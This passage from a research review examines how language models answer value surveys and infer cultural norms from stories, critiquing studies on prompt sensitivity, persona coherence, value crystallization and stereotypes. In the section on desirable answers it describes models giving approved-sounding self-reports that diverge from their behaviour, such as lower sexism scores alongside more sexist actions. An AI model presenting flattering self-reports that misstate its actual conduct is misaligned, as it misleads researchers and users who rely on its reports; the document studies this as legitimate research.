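shift = *d*(*R*, *B*)
alignment = *d*(*B*, *H*) − *d*(*R*, *H*)

Shift measures how far the answer moved. Alignment is positive if the answer moved closer to the human answers. Each cell below gives shift, then alignment.

| Model | Language only | User's country | Role-play | Third person |
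|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.137, −0.005 | 0.166, 0.007 | 0.193, 0.031 | 0.261, 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.105, −0.010 | 0.150, 0.018 | 0.192, 0.019 | 0.209, 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.128, 0.012 | 0.168, 0.038 | 0.216, 0.059 | 0.238, 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.128, −0.034 | 0.169, −0.007 | 0.216, 0.020 | 0.255, 0.034 |

Translation alone changed the models' answers, and in three of the four models it moved them slightly away from the answers of people interviewed in the target language. The data contain 21,008 answers, one for each combination of model, prompt, question and pairing, so some of the shift may be variation that repeating the same prompt would also produce.

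Telling a model "I am from Jordan" moved its answers a little further than translation did, even though the user hadn't asked for a Jordanian's opinion. Wedgwood and colleagues leave open whether a model should adapt to its user in this way. If it does, its answers no longer reflect only its own values.

Role-play and third-person prompts both ask for somebody else's view, so a change in answers under either one isn't a sign of instability. The two should still agree with each other, but often they didn't. Third-person prompts gave better alignment than role-play in all 13 pairings for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, in 11 for Qwen and in 7 for Claude. This comparison is complicated by the fact that every prompt ended by telling an unsure model to choose the option closest to "your view", which conflicts with a request to predict another person's answer. Gemini also gave usable answers to only 79% of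 the third-person questions.

The gains were largest where a country differs most visibly from the model's default. Jordan had the best third-person result for three of the models, and religion was the easiest topic. For GPT-5.4, alignment improved by only 0.010 for Great Britain and 0.025 for the United States, and trust in institutions remained difficult.

Khan and colleagues reached a bleaker conclusion about role-play. On average, the distance between their models' answers and people's answers was 6.14 times the distance between different countries' answers. After they optimised the prompts automatically, the ratio was still 1.94. The two studies are compatible, because a prompt can move a model's answers closer to people's and still leave them far apart. GPT-5.4's distance from the human answers fell only from 0.343 to 0.270 under the third-person prompt. Some distance is also unavoidable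 when one answer has to represent a population whose members disagree.

### Human answers shift too

People are also sensitive to wording, and pollsters manage this by varying the form of the question and averaging the answers. That only partly supports surveying models, because models don't always react to wording as people do. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) tested nine models for five known human biases. None matched people on all five, and every model also reacted to changes that should make no difference. In a housing experiment, *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found that question order altered the estimates from Qwen, Gemma 3, Llama and Mistral models, while the human shift was indistinguishable from zero. But that study didn't directly test whether the models were more sensitive than the people.

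Averaging answers across prompts has some support. *The Generation Gap* (2024) used eight prompts for each of 249 World Values Survey questions, and the answers were inconsistent on 56.3% of the questions. But on 95.5% of the questions, more than half the answers fell on one option or its neighbours, so the study treated the average as representative.

Whether this is justified depends on the kind of error. Write the score under version *k* of a question as

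*y*ₖ = *v* + *b*ₖ + *e*ₖ

where *v* is the model's underlying answer, *b*ₖ is the push from the format and *e*ₖ is random error. Averaging over many versions shrinks the random error, just as repeated runs do. The push from the format cancels only if the versions push equally in opposite directions. Eight paraphrases that all list "very important" first leave the position bias intact. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) therefore reversed the scale for half of its samples, after finding that a reversal moved the average answers of models built on the small Phi-3-mini by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

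Averaging over balanced versions of a question produces a number even when the model has no underlying answer. The model that always picks the first option has no *v*, but its average is still 2.5. An average can also hide a contradiction, as when GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral under one wording and disagreed under another. Reporting the difference between versions alongside the average reveals both problems.

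Shen's team found that correcting for the labels and order of the options helped most where the bias was large. They put the options in every rotated order, estimated how much the model favoured each label, and removed that preference. The mismatch rate between prompt styles fell from 60% to 27% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 14% to 12% for Qwen2.5 72B. Most models stayed above 20%, which means that much of the instability had other causes.

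A model's answer can change with the wording of a question because the model tends to say that it approves, or to affirm whatever the question asks. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models on moral dilemmas. He asked both whether the model approved of an act and whether it opposed it, reversed the order of the options, and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels. On a scale where 1 is the strongest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards the last option. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning showed almost no bias with "yes" and "no", but with neutral labels it had a bias of 0.42 towards the affirmative answer to either question. Averaging over both option orders would not remove this bias if a researcher asked only about approval.

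When Huang also balanced the opposing questions, a consistent judgment emerged. He also collected numerical ratings under 24 forms, which ranked the dilemmas similarly. These ratings agreed closely with decisions in free text (median *r* = 0.87). This is good evidence that careful averaging can recover a signal, at least for moral dilemmas.

### Are newer models steadier?

Röttger's team expected that more thorough training might make future models more consistent, and some recent results fit that expectation. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), 82.7% of model-question pairs produced the same answer in all 33 draws, even though 12 of those draws reversed the order of the options. Models chose an option only 2.1 percentage points more often when it came first, but their answers were 8.7 points more consistent when their preferred verdict came first. GPT-5-mini was an exception, with order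 effects of up to 23.3 points in follow-up questions. These questions test whether models give in to users, so the results may not carry over to value surveys.

Huang allows a more direct comparison because it gave older and newer models the same dilemmas. Neither release date nor size predicted which models had the least bias. Claude Opus 5 was sensitive to the answer word, position and label when its reasoning was off, but all its biases were small at maximum reasoning. Because these tests used moral dilemmas rather than survey items, it is still unclear whether newer models answer value questionnaires more consistently.

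## Do survey answers describe one stable persona?

One item in Schwartz's questionnaire reads "It is important to her to take care of people she is close to". A model might always give it the top rating, however the researcher words the question or orders the options. A persona also requires the model's answers to be consistent with each other, so a model that puts caring for others first should not also put controlling them first. The traits must also persist outside the questionnaire, in advice and conversations where nobody has asked about values.

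### Four readings of one answer

The top rating for care for others might reflect a disposition, meaning a lasting tendency to favour care that also shapes the model's other writing. If so, the model should also favour care in tasks that never mention values.

Survey answers that express care for people might describe only the assistant character. Companies train their models to answer as a helpful and harmless assistant, and such a character would naturally claim to care about people. The claim would be true while the model plays the assistant, but might stop being true once a prompt gives it another role.

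The model's ratings might also reflect which answers people approve of. If so, they should be closer to the approved end of the scale when an item's purpose is obvious than when it is hidden. Or the model might be repeating survey text it memorized in training, in which case it may respond differently to a new item with the same meaning.

These readings overlap, because a trained character that appeared in every task would be a disposition for most practical purposes. They differ mainly in where they predict the answer will stop holding.

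### Do the answers fit together?

People who care a lot about power tend to care less about benevolence, and people who value novelty tend to value independence too. Schwartz's circle summarises these patterns by placing compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' answers form the same circle. It used six models that are now old: GPT-4 in its March 2023 version, Gemini 1.0 Pro, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of Gemma 2.

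Each run put all 57 items of the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire into one prompt, and each type of prompt had 300 runs. For every pair of the 19 values, the team calculated how closely the two scores rose and fell together across runs. They turned these correlations into a map using multidimensional scaling, which places strongly correlated values close together on a plane. The answers of 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups supplied the human map. The team then rotated and shifted each model's map to fit the human one as well as possible, and added up the squared distances that remained:

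misfit = Σᵢ ‖*m*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ‖²

Here *m*ᵢ and *h*ᵢ are the positions of value *i* on the model's map and the human map. The table gives the misfit at a temperature of 0.7. A misfit of 0 would be a perfect match.

| Model | Questionnaire only | One value named | Age, job and hobby | Invented biography | Title and surname |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
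| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The plain questionnaire produced poor maps, but the average ranking of the values usually resembled the human one, with benevolence near the top and dominance near the bottom. The exception was GPT-4 under the plain prompt. A model can therefore match people's average priorities without matching how those priorities go together.

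Rozen and colleagues give two reasons for the poor maps. In some cases, a model's answers hardly varied between runs, leaving almost nothing to correlate. In others, the model answered differently on items meant to measure the same value. They conclude that researchers can't treat language models as individuals with coherent priorities.

Identical answers don't count against a stable persona, though contradictory answers about one value do. The circle describes how people differ from one another, so one person with unwavering views who filled in the questionnaire 300 times would not produce it either. The test checks whether repeated runs resemble a population, and a model with a perfectly stable persona would fail it.

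### Does the special prompt reveal a persona or create one?

The prompt that names one value, which Rozen and colleagues call a value anchor, tells the model to answer as a person who prioritises that value, such as somebody who obeys all rules and laws or somebody who protects the environment from pollution. The anchored value then scored highest. Its neighbours on the circle also scored high, and scores fell towards the opposite side. Averaged over all the anchors, the scores traced roughly a sine curve for every model except Gemma 2 9B. Neighbouring values now rose and fell together from run to run, so the correlations between values reproduced the human circle.

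This prompt creates the personas. The same model answered as a rule-follower in one run and as an environmentalist in another, so neither can be the character it had before the instruction. The experiment does show that the model knows how values fit together, because the prompt names one value and the model fills in the other 18 much as a person with that priority would. A novelist who can write a convincing miser and a convincing saint has the same kind of knowledge. For some models, much less instruction was enough. An invented biography worked as well as an anchor for GPT-4, and a title and surname worked almost as well for Gemma 2 9B.

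### Self-correlation distance

Libovický applied a similar test to the World Values Survey. He put 143 questions to four small models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, EuroLLM 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, asking all the questions in one conversation and treating each conversation as one respondent. For every pair of questions *i* and *j*, he calculated the correlation across conversations, *m*ᵢⱼ, and the correlation across people in a country, *h*ᵢⱼ. The self-correlation distance is the size of the difference between the two tables of correlations:

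distance = √( Σᵢⱼ (*m*ᵢⱼ − *h*ᵢⱼ)² )

Suppose that wanting a public role for religion and wanting mothers of young children to stay at home correlate at 0.3 among people but at 0.9 across a model's conversations. That pair adds (0.9 − 0.3)² = 0.36 to the sum. The published figures are evidently on a different scale, because the diagonal of a table for 143 questions alone would have a size of √143 ≈ 12, while the human tables have a size of about 1.66. The figures are therefore informative only when compared with each other.

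When Libovický had Mistral 7B reason before answering and sampled its replies, its average answers were about as close to Americans' as one Western country's are to another's. But its self-correlation distance from Americans was 1.62, while the distance between any two countries in the comparison was at most 0.95. Across all models and set-ups, the self-correlation distance from people ranged from about 1.1 to 2.1. Set-ups whose average answers were closer to people's tended to have larger self-correlation distances.

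Libovický concludes that the models impose more rigid patterns than people do, with answers that follow from one another too neatly. His figures support this only in part. The overall strength of the correlations was 2.80 for that Mistral set-up and 3.33 for Qwen when it gave only a score, both well above the human 1.66. But Llama 3 reached just 0.90 when it gave only a score. When it reasoned first, its strength was 1.70, close to the human figure, but its distance was still 1.29, because the links were between different questions than in people's answers.

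Two features of the design make these results harder to connect to a persona. The questions share a conversation, so later answers may follow earlier ones, as in Hyland and colleagues' single-prompt runs. Libovický also changed phrases such as "your life" to "human life" to avoid refusals, which makes the items less like self-reports. Noise also adds to the distance, since correlations from a limited number of conversations are imprecise. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* offers a baseline for judging this. It shuffles the average answers to each question among demographic groups 1,000 times, which preserves the answers but destroys the links between questions.

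### Items that reveal what they measure

A model might answer consistently, giving similar ratings to every item about agreeableness, simply because the items look alike. One standard personality item, for example, asks whether respondents see themselves as having "a forgiving nature", and the word "forgiving" makes the trait obvious. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, call such items transparent and argue that transparency makes the scores converge.

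Researchers tested eight open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS families on two Schwartz questionnaires and two personality questionnaires. On the 40-item Schwartz questionnaire, the value an item targets explained 53% of the variation in a model's ratings on average, compared with 23% for random groupings. Given an item and the definition of a value or trait, the models could usually judge whether the two matched. Their average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms, ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 across the four questionnaires. A simple program that compares the meaning of sentences assigned 77% to 81% of the items to the right value or trait, so the text of the items contains clues to what they measure.

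For comparison, the team used Value Portrait, a dataset whose items don't make obvious which value they measure. It pairs 104 real queries, from chatbot logs and advice columns, with 520 possible replies. One query is about whether to invite a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how similar the replies were to their own thinking, with 46 raters per reply, and had filled in value and personality questionnaires. A reply was labelled with a value if the correlation between its ratings and people's scores on that value was above 0.3 or below -0.3.

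Song and colleagues did not ask the models to write anything. They calculated how probable each model found each ready-made reply, and averaged the results for each value *c*:

score(*c*) = average of log *P*(reply | query) over all replies labelled *c*

These generation scores ranked the ten values very differently from the questionnaires. The rank correlation between the two Schwartz questionnaires averaged 0.74, but between generation scores and the longer questionnaire it was 0.31. Replies with the same label scored no more alike than replies grouped at random, and models were poor at identifying the value a reply was supposed to express (F1 of 0.10). Song and colleagues take this as evidence that these models may not have stable dispositions, and that the questionnaires created the appearance of them.

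The evidence for transparency is much stronger than the evidence for that conclusion. A reply's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and the formula doesn't correct for length, so long replies score lower whatever they express. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a 20-token reply scores −13.9 and a 40-token reply scores −27.7.

The labels are also doubtful. With 46 raters, a correlation beyond 0.3 in either direction arises by chance about 4% of the time. Across 520 replies and ten values, that would produce roughly 220 false labels, and the dataset has only 284 value-associated replies (some with more than one label). If many labels are false, we shouldn't expect replies that share a label to score alike, and no model could recognise which value they measure. Such a noisy measure can't correlate strongly with anything, so the 0.31 correlation is weak evidence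 about whether the questionnaire scores are wrong.

An answer to a survey item can be true even when it is obvious what the item measures. People also recognise what "a forgiving nature" refers to, and a forgiving person will answer all such items alike. But when items are this transparent, similar ratings on similar items are poor evidence of a persona, because a model could produce them without having one.

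### Persona prompts as a confound

Researchers often give the model a persona before asking the survey questions. Song and colleagues tested the effect by giving seven of the models eight personas, such as a man, a woman, a person over 80 or a right-wing voter. They compared the resulting shifts in values with real group differences in the European Social Survey. They measured agreement with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two shifts point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

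On the 40-item questionnaire, all eight personas shifted the models' answers in the same direction as the real group differences, with similarities of 0.95 for young adults, 0.86 for left-wing voters and 0.69 for right-wing voters. But the shifts were far too large, averaging 0.67 relative to the normal spread of scores, compared with 0.20 for the real group differences. The models seem to have given stereotyped answers for each group.

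Generation scores showed no such agreement, with an average similarity of −0.03. Song and colleagues call these shifts directionally incoherent, but they seem to follow a simpler pattern. The similarity was 0.62 for the female persona and −0.59 for the male one. Women and men depart from the overall average in opposite directions, so the models' scores must have moved in roughly the same direction under both personas. Left-wing (0.65) and right-wing (−0.68) personas produced the same result. Perhaps any instruction to adopt a persona changes the probabilities in a similar way.

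If the instruction to adopt a persona changes a model's answers by itself, a researcher who compares a persona prompt only with a plain prompt will mistakenly attribute that change to the persona's description. Comparing opposite personas, or adding one with no relevant traits, would separate the two effects. When a persona prompt produces coherent answers, as the value anchor did, the coherence comes from the model and prompt together, so it doesn't show that the model has those traits by default.

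### The desirable answer

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. In 2024, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues reported in *Large language models show human-like social desirability biases in survey responses* that models have this bias too. Song and colleagues cite the paper to support their claim that models exaggerate desirable traits and play down undesirable ones once they can infer what a question measures. In their own later data, questionnaire scores favoured benevolence, universalism and agreeableness over power and neuroticism. They suggest that training for safety and helpfulness produces this pattern.

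That ranking is weak evidence of bias. People across many cultures also rank benevolence high and power low, as in the human data from the study by Rozen and colleagues. And if training made a model helpful, rating helpfulness highly may be both the approved answer and the accurate one.

A researcher could separate a performance for the assessor from a report of a disposition by keeping an item's content the same and varying how obvious the assessment is. Only a performance should weaken as the assessment becomes harder to detect. The comparison of questionnaires with generation scores comes close to this test, but it also changes the content and the scoring. Researchers can also compare a model's answers with its behaviour. Jung and colleagues found that models with lower sexism scores tended to act in more sexist ways, which is hard to reconcile with accurate self-reports and fits a desirability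 bias well.

### The case for a stable core

The most extensive argument that models have values of their own comes from *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, September 2026), a survey of 106 models. It defines a model's values as a latent and stable structure of preferences that the model's judgments reflect across many contexts. On this definition, answers may vary a great deal as long as they vary around a fixed centre, so showing that one answer changes with the prompt doesn't refute the claim that a model has values. Human traits are similar, since a sociable person also has quiet days.

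To look for such a centre, the team asked every model 242 World Values Survey questions in each of 625 contexts, about 150,000 queries per model. The contexts described situations that varied in economic pressure, social norms, community risk and social hierarchy, with five levels of each (5⁴ = 625). The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which have all since had successors. The team converted the answers of the models and of about 95,000 people into scores on Schwartz's ten values, then measured how far apart the distributions were.

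Most models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other (the largest distance between countries was 0.484). About 92% of the squared gap came from where a model's average lay, and the rest came from the shape of its distribution. Of 21 representative models, 11 also varied less than the least varied national population. Zhang and colleagues call this pattern value crystallization and propose that training compresses many human perspectives into a concentrated and idealized core.

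Several other results fit this account. Distributions became tighter in later generations of the GPT, Qwen and Llama families. The situations changed scores for power, stimulation and hedonism but left universalism and benevolence largely unchanged, as one would expect if some values are more firmly fixed than others. A statistical model of the effects of situation and reasoning explained 60% of the variation in the scores on average, so much of that variation is systematic. Such steady averages across hundreds of situations and so many companies would be surprising if models merely reacted to the words of each question.

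### A core, shared training or a shared response style?

A shared habit of rating things highly could produce much of the distance between models and people. The paper describes no centring, which would remove such a habit from the scores. Suppose a model scores 0.15 higher than a country on each of the ten values but ranks them identically. The distance between the two averages is then

√(10 × 0.15²) ≈ 0.47

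which is almost the largest distance between any two countries. The human results contain a hint that rating habits matter. Zhang and colleagues sort people into five types, and one of them, about a quarter of all respondents, scores low on all ten values, a pattern that centring would largely remove. A shared rating habit can't explain everything, since the models also differ from people in which values they rank highest, but centred scores would show how much of the gap remains.

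The rankings depend on which items count towards which values, and five language models decided this by majority vote. All five agreed that an item about the importance of friends measures stimulation and conformity. A model that calls friends very important therefore raises its score on both, even though the two values lie on opposing sides of Schwartz's circle. Benevolence, which concerns the welfare of people one is close to, seems a more natural choice. The labelling models included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were also surveyed, so agreement between them may reflect a shared misreading.

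The comparison of spread has a different problem, because the human figure measures differences between people, while the model figure measures how much one model's answers change between situations. A single person who answered the survey in 625 imagined situations might also vary less than a whole country. The small spread is still evidence that a model's average is steady across these situations, but it can't show that models are more uniform than individual people.

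Companies train their models on overlapping text and reward similar behaviour, so agreement between 106 models isn't 106 independent pieces of evidence. Training could still produce a core, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to training. Their comparisons of models before and after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests, are the most useful part of the design here. Tuning moved the models' averages in directions that differed between families, which fits the idea of a trained assistant character better than one core that all models share.

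The individual results also look less like a single core than the paper's summary suggests. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.505 from the human average, while ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 was only 0.536 away. In the paper's table, the closed models had a higher average spread than the open ones (0.159 against 0.110), although Zhang and colleagues describe the closed models as the most tightly packed. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest spread, at 0.480.

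The core isn't especially rigid either. In Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, the two small models that the team tried to steer, prompting alone moved most of the ten values by a meaningful amount. One prompt raised Qwen's power score from 0.44 to 0.85. The paper's first evidence of rigidity comes from a different kind of task, in which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly chose the wrong emoji for a tweet, which shows a persistent error but isn't evidence about values.

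The survey provides good evidence that many models answer value questions in a characteristic way, even when the situation described changes greatly. A disposition, an assistant character or a habit of choosing approved answers could each explain this consistency. Each of the 150,000 queries per model ended in a survey item with a rating scale, so the survey doesn't test whether models show the same priorities when nobody asks about them.

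## How are norms inferred from narratives, and what has this shown?

A researcher can give a model a story and ask which norms the story brings to mind, instead of asking about values directly. Liu and colleagues did this with film plots from four countries. They doubt that a model's answer about how important interesting work is to "an average Chinese" person will carry over to real cases. A model learns from many authors' writing as a single unattributed stream, which in their view gives it an authoritative "voice from nowhere" rather than any particular person's point of view. They also argue that stories are closer to how culture works, because culture shapes people's everyday judgments without anyone asking about values.

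Liu's thesis reports the same findings but describes the task more modestly. The paper has the model "reason about" norms, while the thesis has it "recall" norms that a narrative invokes. The thesis's wording is easier to defend because the procedure records only what the model writes. Both tested GPT-4o, although the paper's title refers to GPT-4.

### From a film plot to a set of norms

The plots came from English Wikipedia, with 20 each for films made in China, India, Iran and the United States. The team chose them at random from films whose plot summaries were of medium length for their country. The themes included family, romance, rural life, politics and police work.

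Three people with a background in the film's country read each plot and wrote three to five norms that they thought people there would accept. Each norm had the form "It is [judgment] [action]", as in "It is rude to curse at people". The annotators tied each norm to a verb in the plot and could pick the judgment from a list of 625 adjectives. The format and the list come from *Social Chemistry 101*, a 2020 project on everyday norms.

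GPT-4o wrote five norms for each plot under each of two prompts. One named no culture, and the other asked it to answer as someone with, for example, an Iranian cultural background. That makes 800 norms from the model. The paper's regression appears to cover 1,657 norms, so slightly more than half came from people. (The paper reports 396 to 441 human-written norms per country, but 20 films with three writers and five norms each allow at most 300. Those counts probably include GPT-4o's norms.)

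A separate group of 56 people rated the norms, with five raters for each. They scored each statement from 1 to 5 on how accurately it described a norm in their country and on how culture-specific the norm was, from 1 for common across cultures to 5 for exclusive to theirs. They also said whether it reinforced a stereotype.

Nearly all the writers and raters lived in English-speaking countries, because the recruitment platform operates only there. Each had to have spent at least five of the past 15 years in the country they represented. They first answered questions about five pictures of things like a flag and a festival, to bring that country's culture to mind. This may have affected the comparison with GPT-4o, since a person who has just described the Iranian new year is probably more likely to write a distinctively Iranian norm.

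### One story, three norms

Suppose a film is about a father in Chengdu who works through the Lunar New Year holiday. He misses the New Year's Eve dinner his parents have prepared, and his manager promotes him when he returns to the office. The table shows three norms a reader could infer from this invented plot, with guesses at how Chinese raters would respond.

| Norm | Accuracy | Culture-specificity | Stereotype? |
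|---|---|---|---|
| It is wrong to neglect your family | High | Low | No |
| It is disrespectful to miss New Year's Eve dinner with your parents | High | Fairly high | Probably not |
| It is admirable to work through every holiday | Disputed | Fairly high | Yes |

The vague norm leaves out everything that ties the story to a place, while the culture-specific norm keeps the detail that makes the father's absence serious. The stereotype presents one man's conduct, which the film may well be criticising, as something a whole country admires. Readers can't tell from the plot alone which reading is right, because it describes what people did and readers have to infer the rule.

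A model that always chose the vague norm would score well on accuracy, because hardly anyone would disagree with it. Liu and colleagues therefore also measure culture-specificity, but their scale measures how exclusive a norm is to a culture, which is not quite how much it reveals about that culture. For example, the dinner norm is informative about China even though families in Vietnam and Korea also gather for the Lunar New Year.

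Raters must also know how other cultures differ from their own, and the paper's examples show that this is hard. All five Chinese raters gave "It is important to study hard in school" the top accuracy score, but their specificity scores were 3, 1, 4, 1 and 5. All five also marked the norm as a stereotype, so a norm in this study can be both accurate and stereotypical.

### Accurate but generic

GPT-4o's norms averaged at least 3.8 out of 5 for accuracy in every country. Their average equaled that of the human-written norms for India and Iran, and was 0.1 higher for the United States and 0.2 lower for China. The paper reports only the Chinese gap as statistically significant, but the *p* value it gives for the small American gap, .003, would make that gap significant too.

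The claim that GPT-4o's norms are "significantly less culture-specific" than people's is based on a difference of 0.17 points on a five-point scale (*p* = .037). The difference is statistically significant but small, and people's norms were fairly generic too. Average specificity was between 1.7 and 2.8 in every combination of country and author.

Naming the culture in the prompt made no significant difference to accuracy or specificity. Liu and colleagues suggest that the plots already reveal the culture through names and customs. If so, the default prompt also indicated the culture, and GPT-4o wrote generic norms even when it could infer where the film was set.

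The instructions may explain part of the gap. Human writers were told that their norms should match established norms and practices in their country. GPT-4o was told to explain social norms to a computer that knows as little as a five-year-old and needs "the basics". Both sets of instructions warned against overly generic statements, but a model that follows the request for basics will tend to produce rules that hold everywhere. Giving GPT-4o the human writers' instructions would show how much of the 0.17 gap remains.

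### Recovering stereotypes

Raters saw fewer stereotypes in GPT-4o's norms than in people's. The difference was 0.11 on a scale where 0 means no rater saw a stereotype and 1 means all of them did. People may write more freely about their own group than a model trained to avoid offence does. But GPT-4o may also have avoided stereotypes by being vague, since norms that raters found more culture-specific tended to seem more stereotypical (*r* = 0.46).

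Liu and colleagues changed the task to test whether the stereotypes were absent or just not expressed. They took the quarter of norms that raters had found most stereotypical for each country and added a few whose opposite is a stereotype, for a total of 338. They then had GPT-4o estimate how accurate people from each country would consider these norms, and also give estimates with no country named.

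When no country was named, GPT-4o predicted strong agreement with the norm "It is bad to work all of the time". For China, its most likely prediction was disagreement, although the Chinese raters moderately agreed. It also predicted that most Iranians would strongly agree that living alone as a young bachelor is discouraged, while the Iranian raters were divided. So GPT-4o associated these attitudes with these countries, even though its own norms contained fewer stereotypes.

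Liu and colleagues conclude that the stereotypes are hidden and easy to recover. However, the paper shows results for only four norms and doesn't report how many of the 338 produced a stereotyped estimate, so it is unclear how easy the stereotypes are to recover. In one of the four examples, GPT-4o predicted that Indians would strongly agree that it is commendable to marry within one's own religion, and the Indian raters did agree. Liu and colleagues object that the raters also considered this norm a stereotype, and that a model that repeats it may miss changing attitudes. But a model asked what people in a country think should answer accurately, so this example is weaker evidence of bias than the Chinese one.

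GPT-4o's confidence about Iranians is also hard to interpret. Models' survey answers generally vary less than people's, so a narrow prediction could reflect that tendency rather than an estimate that all Iranians agree. The prediction about China is more informative because its average was wrong.

More recent models do produce stereotypes unprompted in some tasks. Giskard (2026), a company that tests AI systems, analysed more than 650,000 stories by 23 models in ten languages. Each prompt named a single demographic attribute, and the models filled in the rest of the character. Giskard found over 1,500 combinations of attributes that appeared more often than expected. Not all of these are harmful, so it had people and the models rate them for harm. Writing a whole story leaves more room for stereotypes than commenting on an existing plot, because the model has to invent the characters.

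### What follows about bias

Liu and colleagues also used ratings to test which culture GPT-4o is closest to by default. They sampled 20 norms from each country and collected 30 ratings per norm under each prompt. They then compared the ratings with no country named (*P*) with those for a named country (*Q*), using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log(*Q*/*M*), where *M* = ½(*P* + *Q*)

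The sums run over the five possible ratings. The divergence is 0 when the two sets of ratings have the same distribution, and it grows as they overlap less. The average was 0.12 for the United States, 0.20 for Iran, 0.24 for India and 0.33 for China.

Both *P* and *Q* come from GPT-4o, so these figures show that its estimate for an unspecified person is closest to its estimate for an American. They don't compare the model with actual Americans or Chinese people. The prediction about overwork suggests that the model has a distorted picture of Chinese people, and that distortion alone would increase its distance from China.

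The figures and the recovered stereotypes both come from ratings on a five-point scale. This part of the study is therefore closer to a survey than to the story task, and its results may change with the wording and format of the question. Only the findings about the norms GPT-4o wrote itself, including how specific they are, come from asking the model to interpret stories.

Even so, the study supports some practical conclusions about bias. A user who asks GPT-4o about a country's customs may get advice that is correct but too general to help. A company that uses the model to simulate Chinese survey respondents may get caricatures. The results are much weaker evidence of the model's own values, because GPT-4o could write that it is disrespectful to miss the New Year's Eve dinner and still give the dinner no weight when a user asks whether to work that evening.

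### Norms from contrasting actions

Researchers were extracting norms from stories before models like GPT-4o existed. *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019) used Goofus and Gallant, a children's comic strip about one boy who behaves badly and another who behaves well. Because the strip shows which behaviour is acceptable, a program could learn to classify actions without anyone writing down the rules. Each narrative in *Moral Stories* (2020) gives a situation, a character's intention, one action that follows a norm and another that breaks it. In one task, the model has to infer the norm itself. The models of the time produced less diverse norms than people did, so the tendency towards sameness is older than GPT-4o.

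Contrasting two actions helps because a single action can mislead. A model that reads only about the father in Chengdu might conclude that people there are expected to work through the holiday. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to infer the norm whether or not the character follows it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote up to three kinds of scene for each of a set of existing statements about cultural norms. For the dinner norm, the father might be deciding whether to go, switch off his phone and attend, or stay at the office. The correct answer is the same norm in all three scenes.

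The training set contained 1,290 scenes based on 610 norms from 124 countries and regions. The team used it to train Qwen3.5-9B and compared the result with the untrained model, with and without three worked examples in the prompt. An annotator model, GPT-5.6-Luna, scored from 0 to 1 how well each inferred norm matched the reference norm.

| Version of Qwen3.5-9B | New scenes of the same kinds | *Moral Stories* |
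|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.660 | 0.798 |
| Untrained, with three examples | 0.763 | 0.852 |
| Trained on contrasting scenes | 0.828 | 0.831 |

Training worked best on scenes built like those in the training set. On 1,000 narratives from *Moral Stories*, where the model saw both the action that followed the norm and the one that broke it, giving the model three examples in the prompt worked better than training it. The trained model's norms shared slightly more wording with the reference norms, but shared wording is a poorer measure of whether two norms express the same rule.

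Zhang and colleagues then gave the inferred norms to a second model, Qwen3.5-4B, to use when answering 483 questions about situations in different cultures. The second model mentioned the reference norm in 52.4% of its answers without help and in 76.8% when it received norms from the trained model. But it reached 75.4% when an untrained copy of Qwen3.5-4B wrote the norms first. Qwen3.5-4B could evidently identify many of the norms but often left them out when it answered directly. Some of the improvement may have come from the instructions, which for most questions revealed that somebody had broken a norm.

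Two people checked the answers to 50 of these questions without knowing which system had produced them. They found the reference norm in 73% of answers based on the trained model's norms and 75% of answers based on norms from the untrained model given three examples, a difference well within the margin of error. The norm appeared in 51% of answers written without added norms. Writing down the norms first therefore clearly helps, but the benefit of training is less certain.

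If a model can identify a norm that it doesn't mention, GPT-4o's generic norms in the film study may show which norms it tends to mention, not all the norms it can identify. Naming the culture didn't make its norms more specific, but the prompt only gave it a cultural background and included no question about local practice.

Zhang and colleagues warn that a system that supplies country-specific norms can make a country's people seem uniform or turn a common practice into an obligation. Their scores don't detect this well, because they reward agreement with one reference norm and may penalise a valid alternative.

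### Story morals and the spread of human readings

In these studies, a norm is right or wrong for a particular country, but readers can draw different lessons from the same story without any of them being wrong. To study this variety, Wu and Piper (*Lessons Without Borders?*, 2026) took summaries of 14 novels, one from each of 14 countries, and machine-translated each into all 14 languages. Three people wrote a moral for each version, giving 588 human morals. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and five smaller open models did the same task in the role of a native speaker from the relevant country.

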